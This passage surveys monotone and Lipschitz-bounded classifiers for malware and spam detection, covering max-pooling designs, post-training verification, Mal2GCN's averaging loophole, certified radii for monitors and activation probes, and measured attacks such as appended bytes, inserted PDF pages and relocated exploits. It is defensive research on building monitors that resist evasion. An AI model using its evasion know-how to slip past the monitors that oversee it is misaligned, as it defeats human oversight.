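A lattice over two yes/no features stores one value for each combination of features. It is monotone if no stored value falls when one feature goes from 0 to 1, so θ₀₀ ≤ θ₁₀ ≤ θ₁₁ and θ₀₀ ≤ θ₀₁ ≤ θ₁₁. With yes/no features, a lattice can represent every monotone score exactly. But ten features require 1,024 stored values and twenty require more than a million, so designers combine many small lattices that each use a few features. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe deep lattice networks, which stack such lattices in layers, as the most widely used monotone networks in practice. On COMPAS, the deep lattice network had 31,403 learned parameters, while Runje and Shankaranarayana's own network had 2,317 and was slightly more accurate.

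### Maximum pooling with a monotone head

Part of a monotone classifier can be unconstrained if a later step ensures that adding features never lowers the classifier's output. Herzog and colleagues use this design in MalSets, their detector for Android apps. An unconstrained network turns each feature of an app separately into a list of numbers. The detector then takes the highest value in each position across all the lists, and a monotone head turns the result into a score.

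Suppose the network turns "sends text messages" into (3, 0) and "opens a help page" into (−2, 1). An app with only the first feature has the combined list (3, 0). After its author adds the help page, the result depends on the pooling:

| Pooling | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Mean | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Maximum | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |

Only maximum pooling guarantees that neither number falls, whatever the network has learned. The head still needs a constraint, because if it gave the second number a weight of −3, the help page would lower the score. Herzog and colleagues use a linear head with softplus weights.

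Summing would also work if the network's outputs were never negative, which a final ReLU can ensure. Averaging would not work, because adding a feature with a below-average value lowers the mean. Maximum pooling requires the network to process each feature separately, because otherwise a new feature could change the outputs for existing ones.

This design can express any monotone yes/no rule, even with a linear head, if the list has enough positions. For "(a and b) or (c and d)", the four positions can hold the four maximums from Sill's version. The detector adds them up and flags the program when the sum reaches 4.

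### Checking after training

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the weights free and prove monotonicity afterwards. At each training step they sample 1,024 random inputs and add a penalty wherever the score has a negative slope in a feature that should be monotone. When training is finished, they look for the most negative slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. For a network with one hidden layer,

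f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

the slope with respect to feature ℓ is

Σ aᵢ wᵢℓ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Finding the smallest slope is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem for which standard software exists. If the smallest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues increase the penalty and train again.

This method allows networks that a non-negative weight constraint would exclude. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a negative weight but is still monotone, because it rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. The trained network is therefore not limited to convex functions.

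Liu and colleagues also show why a proof is necessary. They trained a network on COMPAS with only the penalty and examined one person's record. The output looked monotone when they varied any one of the four monotone features by itself, but changing several together revealed a violation.

The proof can take a very long time. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with about 1,000 on/off variables, and each hidden unit needs one. The software can stop early and report a lower bound on the smallest slope. If that bound isn't negative, the network is proven monotone. For deeper networks, the researchers train and check two layers at a time. If every pair of layers is monotone, so is the whole network, but a monotone network can still fail this test.

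### Constraining only some of the layers

Fleshman and colleagues write that their method extends to neural networks if the last layer's weights and inputs are non-negative. This condition is too weak. Consider a network with one hidden unit,

h = ReLU(3a − 2c),

whose score is simply h. The last layer's weight is 1 and its input is never negative, so the condition holds. But a program with feature a scores 3, and adding feature c lowers the score to 1. The negative weight in the earlier layer has cancelled part of the evidence before it reaches the last one. In their neural malware detector, Fleshman and colleagues did constrain every layer.

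MalSets can leave its early layers unconstrained because it applies maximum pooling between them and the head. An ordinary network has no such step, so the constraint has to cover every layer from the input to the score.

The output layer can also undo the constraint. Many classifiers calculate one total for "harmful" and another for "harmless", then convert them into probabilities using softmax, so the probability of harm depends on the difference between the totals. If a help file raises the "harmless" total, it lowers the probability of harm, even when every weight is non-negative. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that any non-negative network with a softmax output has an equivalent unconstrained form. A monotone detector therefore needs a single output for harm.

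### Bytes have no useful order

MalConv is a neural network that detects Windows malware from a file's raw bytes. It replaces each byte with eight learned numbers from an embedding table, applies filters to stretches of the file, keeps each filter's highest response and combines these responses into a score. Fleshman and colleagues made its weights non-negative, and almost none of their own attacks succeeded. But *MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) cites three later studies that evaded the constrained version by appending content.

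Kargarnovin and colleagues trace the flaw to the embedding table. Byte values are labels, and byte 66 isn't more of anything than byte 65. Suppose the table gives each byte two numbers instead of eight, and turns 65 into (0.9, 0.1) and 66 into (0.2, 0.7). Changing either byte into the other lowers one of the numbers, so the network isn't monotone in the bytes. Making all the numbers in the table non-negative doesn't help, because the rows still have no order. The composition proof covers only the layers after the table, and an attacker's changes to the file can lower some of the numbers those layers receive.

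This explains why the proof fails, but it doesn't by itself explain those attacks, because appending leaves the program's own bytes in place. MalConv pads every file to 2.1 million bytes with a special value that has its own row in the table. Appended bytes replace some of this padding, and a filter can respond less strongly to them than to the padding. Because MalConv keeps only each filter's highest response, the score can fall this way only if that response came from the padding or from the end of the original file. Kargarnovin and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the table's effect, so it is unclear how much the table contributed to the successful attacks.

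Their own attack instead adds harmless-looking code to the malware's source code and recompiles the program, which changes bytes throughout the file. Although the attack only adds to the source code, it destroys byte patterns that MalConv relied on, so no constraint on byte additions would cover it.

### Averaging over functions

Kargarnovin and colleagues designed the detector Mal2GCN to avoid the embedding problem. It divides a program into functions, the named blocks of code that call one another. For each function, it counts the occurrences of 500 common system calls and 500 common text strings. Added code can only raise these counts. Two graph layers then mix each function's numbers with those of its callers and the functions it calls. The detector averages the results over all functions and passes the average to a classifier head. In the constrained version, the researchers set negative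 weights to zero after each pass through the training data.

They tested the detectors on 2,000 modified programs, all made from the source code of a single tool for disguising malware:

| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary programs | Detection rate on modified malware |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.98% | 7.15% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 90.50% | 0.08% |
| Mal2GCN | 97.44% | 40.05% |
| Mal2GCN, only head non-negative | not reported | 8.55% |
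| Mal2GCN, only graph layers non-negative | not reported | 98.85% |
| Mal2GCN, all non-negative | 96.41% | 100% |

Constraining only the head made Mal2GCN easier to evade than it was with no constraint. Constraining only the graph layers gave nearly full protection, but about 23 of the 2,000 programs still evaded detection. In that version, additions to a program can only raise the numbers that reach the head, but raising some of those numbers can still lower the head's malware score.

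Kargarnovin and colleagues claim that the fully constrained detector is robust to harmless or junk code added to the malware's source code. Their proof treats averaging as non-decreasing. This is true when the number of functions stays the same, but an attacker can add a new function that lowers the average.

Take a program with one function whose value is 4, and assume for simplicity that each graph layer has a weight of 1 and no bias. The average is 4. The attacker now adds an empty function and a call to it from the original one. The graph layer weights each function's value by

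1 / √(dᵢdⱼ),

where dᵢ is the number of functions connected to function i, counting itself. Both functions now have d = 2, so every weight is 1/2. Each function gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and the average falls from 4 to 2. The second graph layer leaves it at 2. The attacker has removed nothing, yet the number that reaches the head has halved.

The proof does hold when the attacker only adds code inside existing functions and creates no new calls between the program's own functions. The counts can then only rise, and the connections stay the same. The test attack inserted system calls and text strings into existing functions, so the 100% detection rate supports this narrower guarantee. Kargarnovin and colleagues didn't test attacks that add functions.

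Replacing both kinds of averaging with sums would close the gap, because the numbers are never negative, so a new function could never lower a sum. Kargarnovin and colleagues tried a sum and a maximum for the final step, but chose the average when they tuned the detector on ordinary programs.

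## Lipschitz bounds and verified limits on score changes

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a score can fall when an attacker removes or rewords content, which monotonicity doesn't do. The protection the bound gives a flagged input depends on how far the input's score is above the threshold.

### The certified radius

Suppose a monitor flags an input x because its score f(x) is at least the threshold τ. The margin is the difference, m = f(x) − τ. If L is the monitor's Lipschitz constant, or any number above it, the radius follows in three steps:

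1. A change from x to x′ moves the score by at most L‖x − x′‖, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L‖x − x′‖.
2. The new score can be below τ only if L‖x − x′‖ is greater than m.
3. So no change of size m/L or less can get the input past the monitor.

The certified radius is

r = m / L.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this takes little computation. Once a designer knows L, a single run of the classifier gives both the decision and its radius. If the classifier computes one total per class instead of a single score, m is the gap between the two highest totals. The radius is then m/(√2 L) in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, because one change to the input can both lower the winning total and raise the other.

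A linear probe computes a score s = w₀ + z·w from a vector z of averaged activations. Changing z by δ changes the score by δ·w, which is at most ‖δ‖ × ‖w‖, so L is the length of w. If that length is 2 and the margin is 3, the radius is 3/2 = 1.5, and no shorter change to z can flip the decision. This bound is exact. For example, w = (1.2, 1.6) has length 2, and moving z by (−0.9, −1.2), a distance of 1.5, lowers the score by 1.08 + 1.92 = 3. Any further step in that direction gets past the probe. However, the radius applies to z, while attackers write text, and how far a reworded request moves z depends on the language model that computes it.

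For a linear detector with yes/no features, like the five-feature one, L is the largest absolute weight. Suppose L is 0.5 and the margin is again 3. Changing five features lowers the score by at most 2.5, so the attacker must change at least six. Changing six lowers the score to the threshold at best, so the attacker must change at least seven if the detector also flags scores equal to the threshold.

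A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. If a monitor misses a piece of malware, the certificate only guarantees that the monitor will also miss every version within the certified radius.

### Why the constant means little by itself

A small Lipschitz constant L is easy to get by rescaling. Dividing every score and the threshold by 100 divides both L and the margin by 100, so the radius stays the same.

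A large margin can be just as misleading. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small photograph. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network's margin fell more slowly, and its certified radius was about 0.24.

The radius also depends on the units of the input. If a detector records file size in kilobytes instead of bytes, the same edit becomes a thousand times smaller. Researchers who work with images often use a radius of 36/255, where each color value lies between 0 and 1. An attacker could use the whole radius to move a single color value by 36 of its 255 steps. If the attacker changed all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 color image equally, each could move by only about two thirds of a step.

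### How designers enforce a bound

For a network layer σ(Wh + b), the bias b cancels out when two inputs are compared, and common activations such as ReLU never increase the distance between two inputs. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. For example, if one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six.

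Spectral normalization divides each W by its spectral norm, so that no layer can stretch anything. Another method uses orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged and so have a spectral norm of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get them:

- Training can include a penalty that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. In practice this only brings W close to orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly fix the constant.
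- The designer can train an unrestricted matrix θ and use a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ.
- The training procedure can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that lead to another one.

The product of the layer bounds is often far above the true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. Ten such pairs would give a bound of 10²⁰, even though the network returns its input unchanged. The certificate would still be valid, but its radius would be too small to be useful. Orthogonal layers reduce the problem, since no layer shrinks what another has stretched.

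Computing the exact constant of a large network is too hard in practice, so designers use upper bounds. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because it makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues point out that the usual way of estimating a spectral norm, repeated multiplication, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. They also describe how a formal check of one published certification program revealed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

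A bounded network also needs training that produces large margins, or its certificates will be correct but close to zero. One common method adds a penalty whenever the margin is smaller than the target radius requires.

### Attention has no global bound

Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of token vectors, so changing one token also changes the weights on the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the usual measures of distance.

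A small case shows the reason. Take three tokens with one number each, 0, c and −c, and set all learned weights to 1. The first token counts all three equally, so its output is their average, 0. If its own value rises slightly above 0, it starts to count c more heavily than −c. The output then rises at a rate of

1/3 + 2c²/3.

This slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, and no single constant bounds it for every value of c.

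Real token vectors can't be arbitrarily large, however. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the set of possible inputs is finite, and that attention does have a Lipschitz constant when all inputs lie within a fixed distance of zero. Designers can also replace the dot product in attention with a measure of the distance between the two vectors. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for this version no longer depends on the size of the input vectors but still depends on the number of tokens, which is a problem for a text monitor because an attacker can make the text longer.

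Recent theoretical work has the same restriction. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), the transformer's attention layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for inputs from a bounded region, which limits how strongly each layer may act. For existing models, *BlockCert* (2025) assumes a suitable bound on every block of layers because its method can't yet prove one.

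### What enforced bounds cost

Researchers have the most experience with images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network without attention that combines orthogonal matrices with a distance-preserving step that shifts some features to neighboring positions in the image. They scaled it to two billion parameters and improved on almost all earlier certified results. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies at the given radius. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000.

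| Images | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained a network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet, its accuracy without attack fell from 57.0% to 41.0%, and it certified only 22.4% of the images. Certified accuracy improves slowly with more training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the data added about five percentage points.

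Transformers are much harder to bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training and changed the parts that have no useful bound. One of these is the residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input. Even if the block has a constant of 1, the sum can double a difference, and twelve such blocks could multiply it by 4,096. For a network with N blocks, Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead,

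((N − 1)/N) × input + (1/N) × block output,

which has a constant of 1 if the block does. They also rescaled attention and removed a normalization step whose slope can become arbitrarily steep.

On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its prediction error was lower than that of a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that nobody may have tuned the baseline carefully. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text:

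| Limit on weight matrices | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the standard one but needed four times as much training text. For a monitor with a margin of 3, a bound of 10 would certify a radius of 0.3, while a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would certify a uselessly small radius of 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far lower, but a certificate has to use a proven bound. The bounded models' small activations suggest that they operate far from the worst case allowed by the product of layer bounds.

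These models predict text, which is harder than monitoring, so a monitor might lose less accuracy. The distance measure would still be a poor match for text attacks. Newhouse and colleagues compare sequences position by position and measure the largest change to any one token's vector. Inserting a single word shifts every later token to a new position, so a minor edit can count as a large change.

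A low Lipschitz bound doesn't always reduce accuracy. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple networks that both reached about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as adversarial attacks grew stronger.

### Attackers who make large changes

The main objection to relying on a certified radius is that malware authors and spammers don't have to keep their changes small. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) mention an attack on Gmail's scanner for malicious PDF files that only required lengthening the file to about seven million bytes. They also found that inserting pages from a harmless document could switch on up to 1,195 of their detector's features. If a linear detector's largest weight were 0.5, that many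 changes could move its score by almost 600, so a margin of 3 would offer no protection.

A bound still increases the number of changes an attacker must make, and some changes have drawbacks for the attacker. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) make this argument for Android malware in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* An app that drops a permission loses the function that needed it. The attacker can hide a suspicious call by encrypting the code around it, but the decryption code may itself look suspicious, and a single mistake can stop the app from working. Adding features is usually safe, though they note that adding many to code that runs can have side effects.

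Their detector, Sec-SVM, is a linear classifier that limits the size of each weight. If an attacker changes K yes/no features, the average drop in score per change satisfies

drop per change ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ largest |w|,

where w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎ and so on are the weights in order of size. An ordinary classifier may put most of its weight on a few features, and an attacker who changes those few gets past it. Suppose the absolute weights of ten features add up to 1. If one feature has all the weight, a single change can lower the score by 1. If all ten have equal weight, each change lowers it by at most 0.1. The maximum entropy spam filter that Lowd and Meek defeated with nine added words had the first kind of problem, since a few of its weights were very large.

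Sec-SVM is trained like an ordinary support vector machine, a standard method that looks for a wide margin between two classes, except that each weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The designer can set tighter limits for features that attackers can change easily. The limits are chosen by searching for values that give high accuracy both on ordinary data and under simulated attacks. The drawback is that the classifier relies on many features, some of them redundant, which makes it harder to describe and inspect.

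Sec-SVM's weights can be negative, so adding harmless-looking features still lowers the score, though more slowly. An attacker with a tool that adds features automatically may be able to make a few dozen extra changes with almost no effort. Setting all the lower limits on the weights to zero would also make the classifier monotone, and the upper limits would still slow down removals.

For text, a better unit is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to this distance. On a collection of news articles, they verified that the classification would stay correct after any single edit for 38.80% of the texts, and after any two edits for 13.93%. These guarantees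 don't cover a spammer who pads a message with a hundred words, because that takes far more than two edits.

Randomized smoothing, the voting scheme behind RS-Del, has the same limitation. Brau and colleagues show that the version with Gaussian noise is a Lipschitz bound in another form. Let p be the share of noisy copies that the classifier flags, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever classifier is underneath. For a majority vote between two labels, the radius is

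r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and 97.7% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and the radius is about 1. The method works with any classifier, including a transformer, but each decision requires many runs. Because those runs only estimate p, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Five properties that hold for every input

A designer can instead bound the effect of only those changes that attackers can make easily. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* does this with five properties, each of which must hold for every possible input. Most verified training checks only that a property holds around the examples in a test set, which can be inadequate in security because new attacks often look different from old ones.

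The classifier flags an input when its score is at least 0, and it converts a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). "Low-cost" features are those that an attacker can change with trivial effort. The five properties are:

1. Monotonicity in chosen features, with the direction reversed for some, such as an account's number of followers.
2. Stability: changing one chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant c.
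3. High confidence: if the classifier gives an input a probability of at least 98%, changing low-cost features never clears it.
4. Redundancy: the designer sorts low-cost features into groups. To clear an input that the classifier flags with high confidence, an attacker must change at least one feature in every group.
5. Small neighborhood: if every feature changes by at most ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c × ε.

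Stability is a Lipschitz bound where the size of a change is the number of features changed. The small neighborhood property is close to a standard Lipschitz bound, with features rescaled so that their units are comparable.

The classifier is a sum of rules. In one example, a rule adds −1.99 to the score if a website doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one web worker, a type of background process. Training alternates between improving the rules and repairing them:

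1. A standard boosting program adds a decision tree, which the system rewrites as rules.
2. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates one of the properties. It expresses the search as an integer linear program, so if the solver shows that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs.
3. If the verifier finds a pair, the system adds a constraint that rules it out, along with every other pair that triggers the same rules. It then trains for one more pass over the data under all the constraints so far.
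4. The system repeats the second and third steps until no violation remains, and then adds the next tree.

For example, the verifier may find that a website with three web workers scores lower than an otherwise identical one with a single worker. The new constraint requires the first score to be at least as high as the second. The constraints can contradict one another, in which case the procedure reports failure instead of returning a classifier. Any classifier it does return is guaranteed to have the specified properties.

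The researchers used three datasets, which contained 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts, and 422,672 examples of links posted on Twitter. Half of the websites secretly used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency ("cryptojacking"). To decide what was expensive for spammers, the researchers studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost an average of about $1,598, and those with longer names about $298.

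Each entry in the table gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate:

| Property enforced | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (boosted trees) | 100%, 0.3% | 87.0%, 2.3% | 99.0%, 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 100%, 0.3% | 83.2%, 3.2% | 96.3%, 3.5% |
| Stability | 100%, 0.3% | 86.0%, 2.1% | 92.9%, 3.3% |
| High confidence | 100%, 0.3% | 86.1%, 2.6% | 97.6%, 5.4% |
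| Redundancy | not used | 85.5%, 3.2% | not used |
| Small neighborhood | 100%, 0.3% | 83.9%, 2.5% | 97.1%, 2.8% |
| All of the above | 100%, 3.2% | 81.6%, 2.4% | not reported |

The researchers call the losses modest, which is fair for spam accounts, but some false positive rates rose sharply on the other two tasks. The rate rose more than tenfold when all the cryptojacking properties applied together, and from 1.5% to 5.4% with the high-confidence property on spam links. Some of the loss comes from the training method. Ordinary boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint reached 99.4% detection and 1.7% false positives on spam links, much better than the rule-based classifier with the same property. Training was also slow, with a median time of 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with one minute for ordinary boosted trees.

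The high-confidence property preserved useful evidence from the low-cost features. The classifier with the property caught 97.6% of the spam links, while comparable trees that ignored all low-cost features caught only 79.9%. But on both Twitter tasks the property covers only one changed low-cost feature at a time, so it gives no guarantee against a spammer who changes both the number of tweets and the share that contain links.

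The strength of the guarantee also depends on the stability constant, which was 8 for the Twitter tasks. A score of 8 corresponds to a probability of 99.97%, so changing one low-cost feature could bring even a near-certain detection down to the threshold. For cryptojacking, the constant was 0.1 for all seven features, so no two websites' scores could differ by more than 0.7. Since some scores are below 0, none can reach 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67%. The stable classifier also passed the high-confidence check, which it could hardly fail because it never flags anything with 98% confidence.

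### Verified limits for PDF malware

In their earlier work on PDF files, Chen and colleagues define distance to fit the way attackers edit. A PDF has a tree structure, and the files in their data have up to 42 main branches, for things such as pages and metadata. The distance between two files is the number of main branches that differ. Inserting a thousand harmless pages changes only the pages branch, so the distance is one.

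The detector is a neural network that takes 3,514 yes/no features as input, each recording whether a certain path exists in the tree. During training, Chen and colleagues calculate, for each number inside the network, a range that covers every value it could take under the permitted edits. For example, if a is 1 and an attacker can set b to 0 or 1, then 2a − b lies between 1 and 2. Carrying these ranges through to the output gives a worst-case score, and the researchers train the network to keep that score on the malicious side. The ranges can be wider than necessary, so failing to verify a file doesn't prove that an attack exists.

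They tested the networks on about 3,400 malicious files. The percentages under the four types of edit show how many files each detector provably still flags, whatever the attacker does within that limit:

| Detector | False positive rate | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches | Insertions in one branch | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
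| Network trained on sample attacks | 0.15% | 98.51% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Verified for one-branch edits | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Verified for one-branch edits and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

Both kinds of detector raised many more false alarms than the ordinary network when they were protected against unlimited insertions. On 2,698 harmless files, the ordinary network raised 2 false alarms, the network verified for one-branch edits raised 15, the monotone trees raised 48, and the network verified for all insertions raised 51. However, the network verified for all insertions resisted deletions far better than the monotone trees did. The deletion figures understate how well the monotone trees resist deletions, because some of the permitted deletions remove the exploit itself,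 so the file is no longer malware.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the detectors with edits outside the verified limits. One black-box attack made random changes to about 500 real malicious files, kept the variants that looked most promising, and ran them in an isolated environment to confirm they were still harmful. It eventually got every file past both the ordinary network and the network verified for one-branch edits, but the last file needed 133 feature changes to evade the ordinary network and 475 to evade the verified one.

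The same attack did poorly against the monotone trees because it often deleted the exploit. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive version that moves the exploit to another place in the file where it still runs. This version got every file past the monotone trees with at most 10 feature changes. They attacked the network verified for one-branch edits by spreading insertions and deletions over many branches, and even the easiest file needed 263 changes. They combined both methods against the network also verified for all insertions, which still detected 44% of the files after three weeks.

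## Experiments on Windows malware and spam

Monotonicity only protects a detector if attackers can't lower its feature values, so Incer and colleagues began their 2018 study by asking how an attacker could easily change each feature. They used records of 1.1 million Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. They labeled a program as malware if at least four of those products flagged it, and 78% of the programs met that threshold.

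An earlier project had extracted about 200,000 yes/no features from these records. Some describe the file itself, and others describe what the program did in a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs software and logs its actions.

### Sorting features by direction

Incer and colleagues kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories, with about 100,000 features. They also rewrote several features so that the attacker's cheap changes could only raise them:

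| Property of the program | Cheap change for an attacker | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it | Feature is 1 if the signature is missing |
| Imported libraries | Add unused ones | Feature is 1 if the program imports the library |
| Number of files opened, written or deleted | Open, write or delete more | One feature for each power of two that the count reaches |
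| Packer, a tool that hides a program's contents | Start using one, or switch to another | Single feature, 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Header data and network addresses | Change them freely | Dropped |
| Sequences of system calls | Break them up with extra calls | Dropped |

Anyone can create a key and sign their own malware with it, so only some signatures are evidence that a program is harmless. Incer and colleagues looked for companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malware in the training data, then checked by hand that each company was well known and trusted.

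Imports needed a different correction because an attacker can easily switch between naming a library in the program's file and loading it while the program runs. If each method had its own feature, switching would lower one feature's value, so the researchers merged the two features.

A program that opens 40 files has the count features for "at least 1", 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If it opens 30 more, it gains the feature for 64 and loses none. A feature for the range 32 to 63 would fall from 1 to 0. Some of the detector's most-used features have names that suggest ranges, such as "FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4". These may be old names for the thresholds that Incer and colleagues describe, but if the experiment used ranges, the guarantee doesn't cover those features.

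Several of the judgments depend on what an attacker would lose by changing a feature. For example, an attacker who already uses a packer could stop, but Incer and colleagues assume that the malware needs it to hide from other antivirus software. The judgments about sandbox features are more doubtful. Ransomware has to read and write files, but it can delay doing so. As Gimenez and colleagues point out, malware can check whether it is running in a virtual machine, and malware that stays idle in the sandbox never sets those features.

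### Detection on later programs

To imitate real use, Incer and colleagues chose five dates. For each one, they trained a monotone and an ordinary detector on 500,000 earlier scans and tested both on the next 40,000. Both detectors were boosted trees aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives detection rates, with the actual false positive rates in brackets:

| Training data up to | Monotone, reduced features | Ordinary, all features |
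|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 57.1% (1.02%) | 68.1% (0.92%) |
| July 2013 | 76.8% (0.78%) | 85.0% (0.81%) |
| November 2013 | 61.6% (1.10%) | 73.7% (0.91%) |
| February 2014 | 56.7% (0.99%) | 69.3% (1.05%) |
| June 2014 | 57.2% (1.08%) | 76.9% (0.90%) |
| **Average** | **61.9% (1.0%)** | **74.6% (0.9%)** |

Incer and colleagues call the average difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security", though the difference ranged from 8 to 20 points. Aging reduced detection more. When the researchers tested the February 2014 detectors on the June 2014 programs, both detection rates were about 24 points lower than on the February programs. The false positive rates also roughly halved, so part of the drop in detection came from the detectors flagging fewer programs overall.

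The 13-point loss combines the effects of monotonicity and a smaller feature set, because the monotone detector had only half the features. An ordinary detector trained on the same reduced features would have separated the two effects, but Incer and colleagues don't report one. The figure is still a fair measure of what the whole design loses, since the guarantee needs both the constraint and suitable features. Herzog and colleagues attribute the loss more narrowly to not letting harmless features count as evidence.

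The study also includes no attacks. To show that ordinary detectors are weak, Incer and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who knew the model needed to change only five features on average to evade detection. Their claim that their own detector is robust rests on the proof and on their judgments about the features.

### Non-negative weights on files and email

Fleshman and colleagues ran attacks on malware detectors and spam filters. In every attack, the attacker was white-box and could only add content. They trained two malware detectors on two million Windows files and tested them on 80,000. One was MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. The other was an n-gram detector, a linear classifier that assigns weights to particular six-byte sequences. They also trained linear spam filters on two public email collections, from 2006 and 2007.

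The table includes AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Detection rate | AUC | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 0.6% |
| N-gram | 95.5% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
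| N-gram, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Spam filter, 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 83.5% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Spam filter, 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 0% |

Appending the 41 most harmless-looking byte sequences got every malicious file past the ordinary n-gram detector. The 4.6% of files that didn't get past ordinary MalConv all had scores that the computer rounded to exactly 1, so the attack had no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could work around this.

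For the 0.6% of files that evaded non-negative MalConv, appending random bytes worked as well as a clever attack. Malware in the training data was smaller than harmless software on average, so the network had learned to treat the padding after each file as weak evidence of malware. Appending any bytes replaced some of that padding and lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest representing padding with zeros so that it can't count as evidence.

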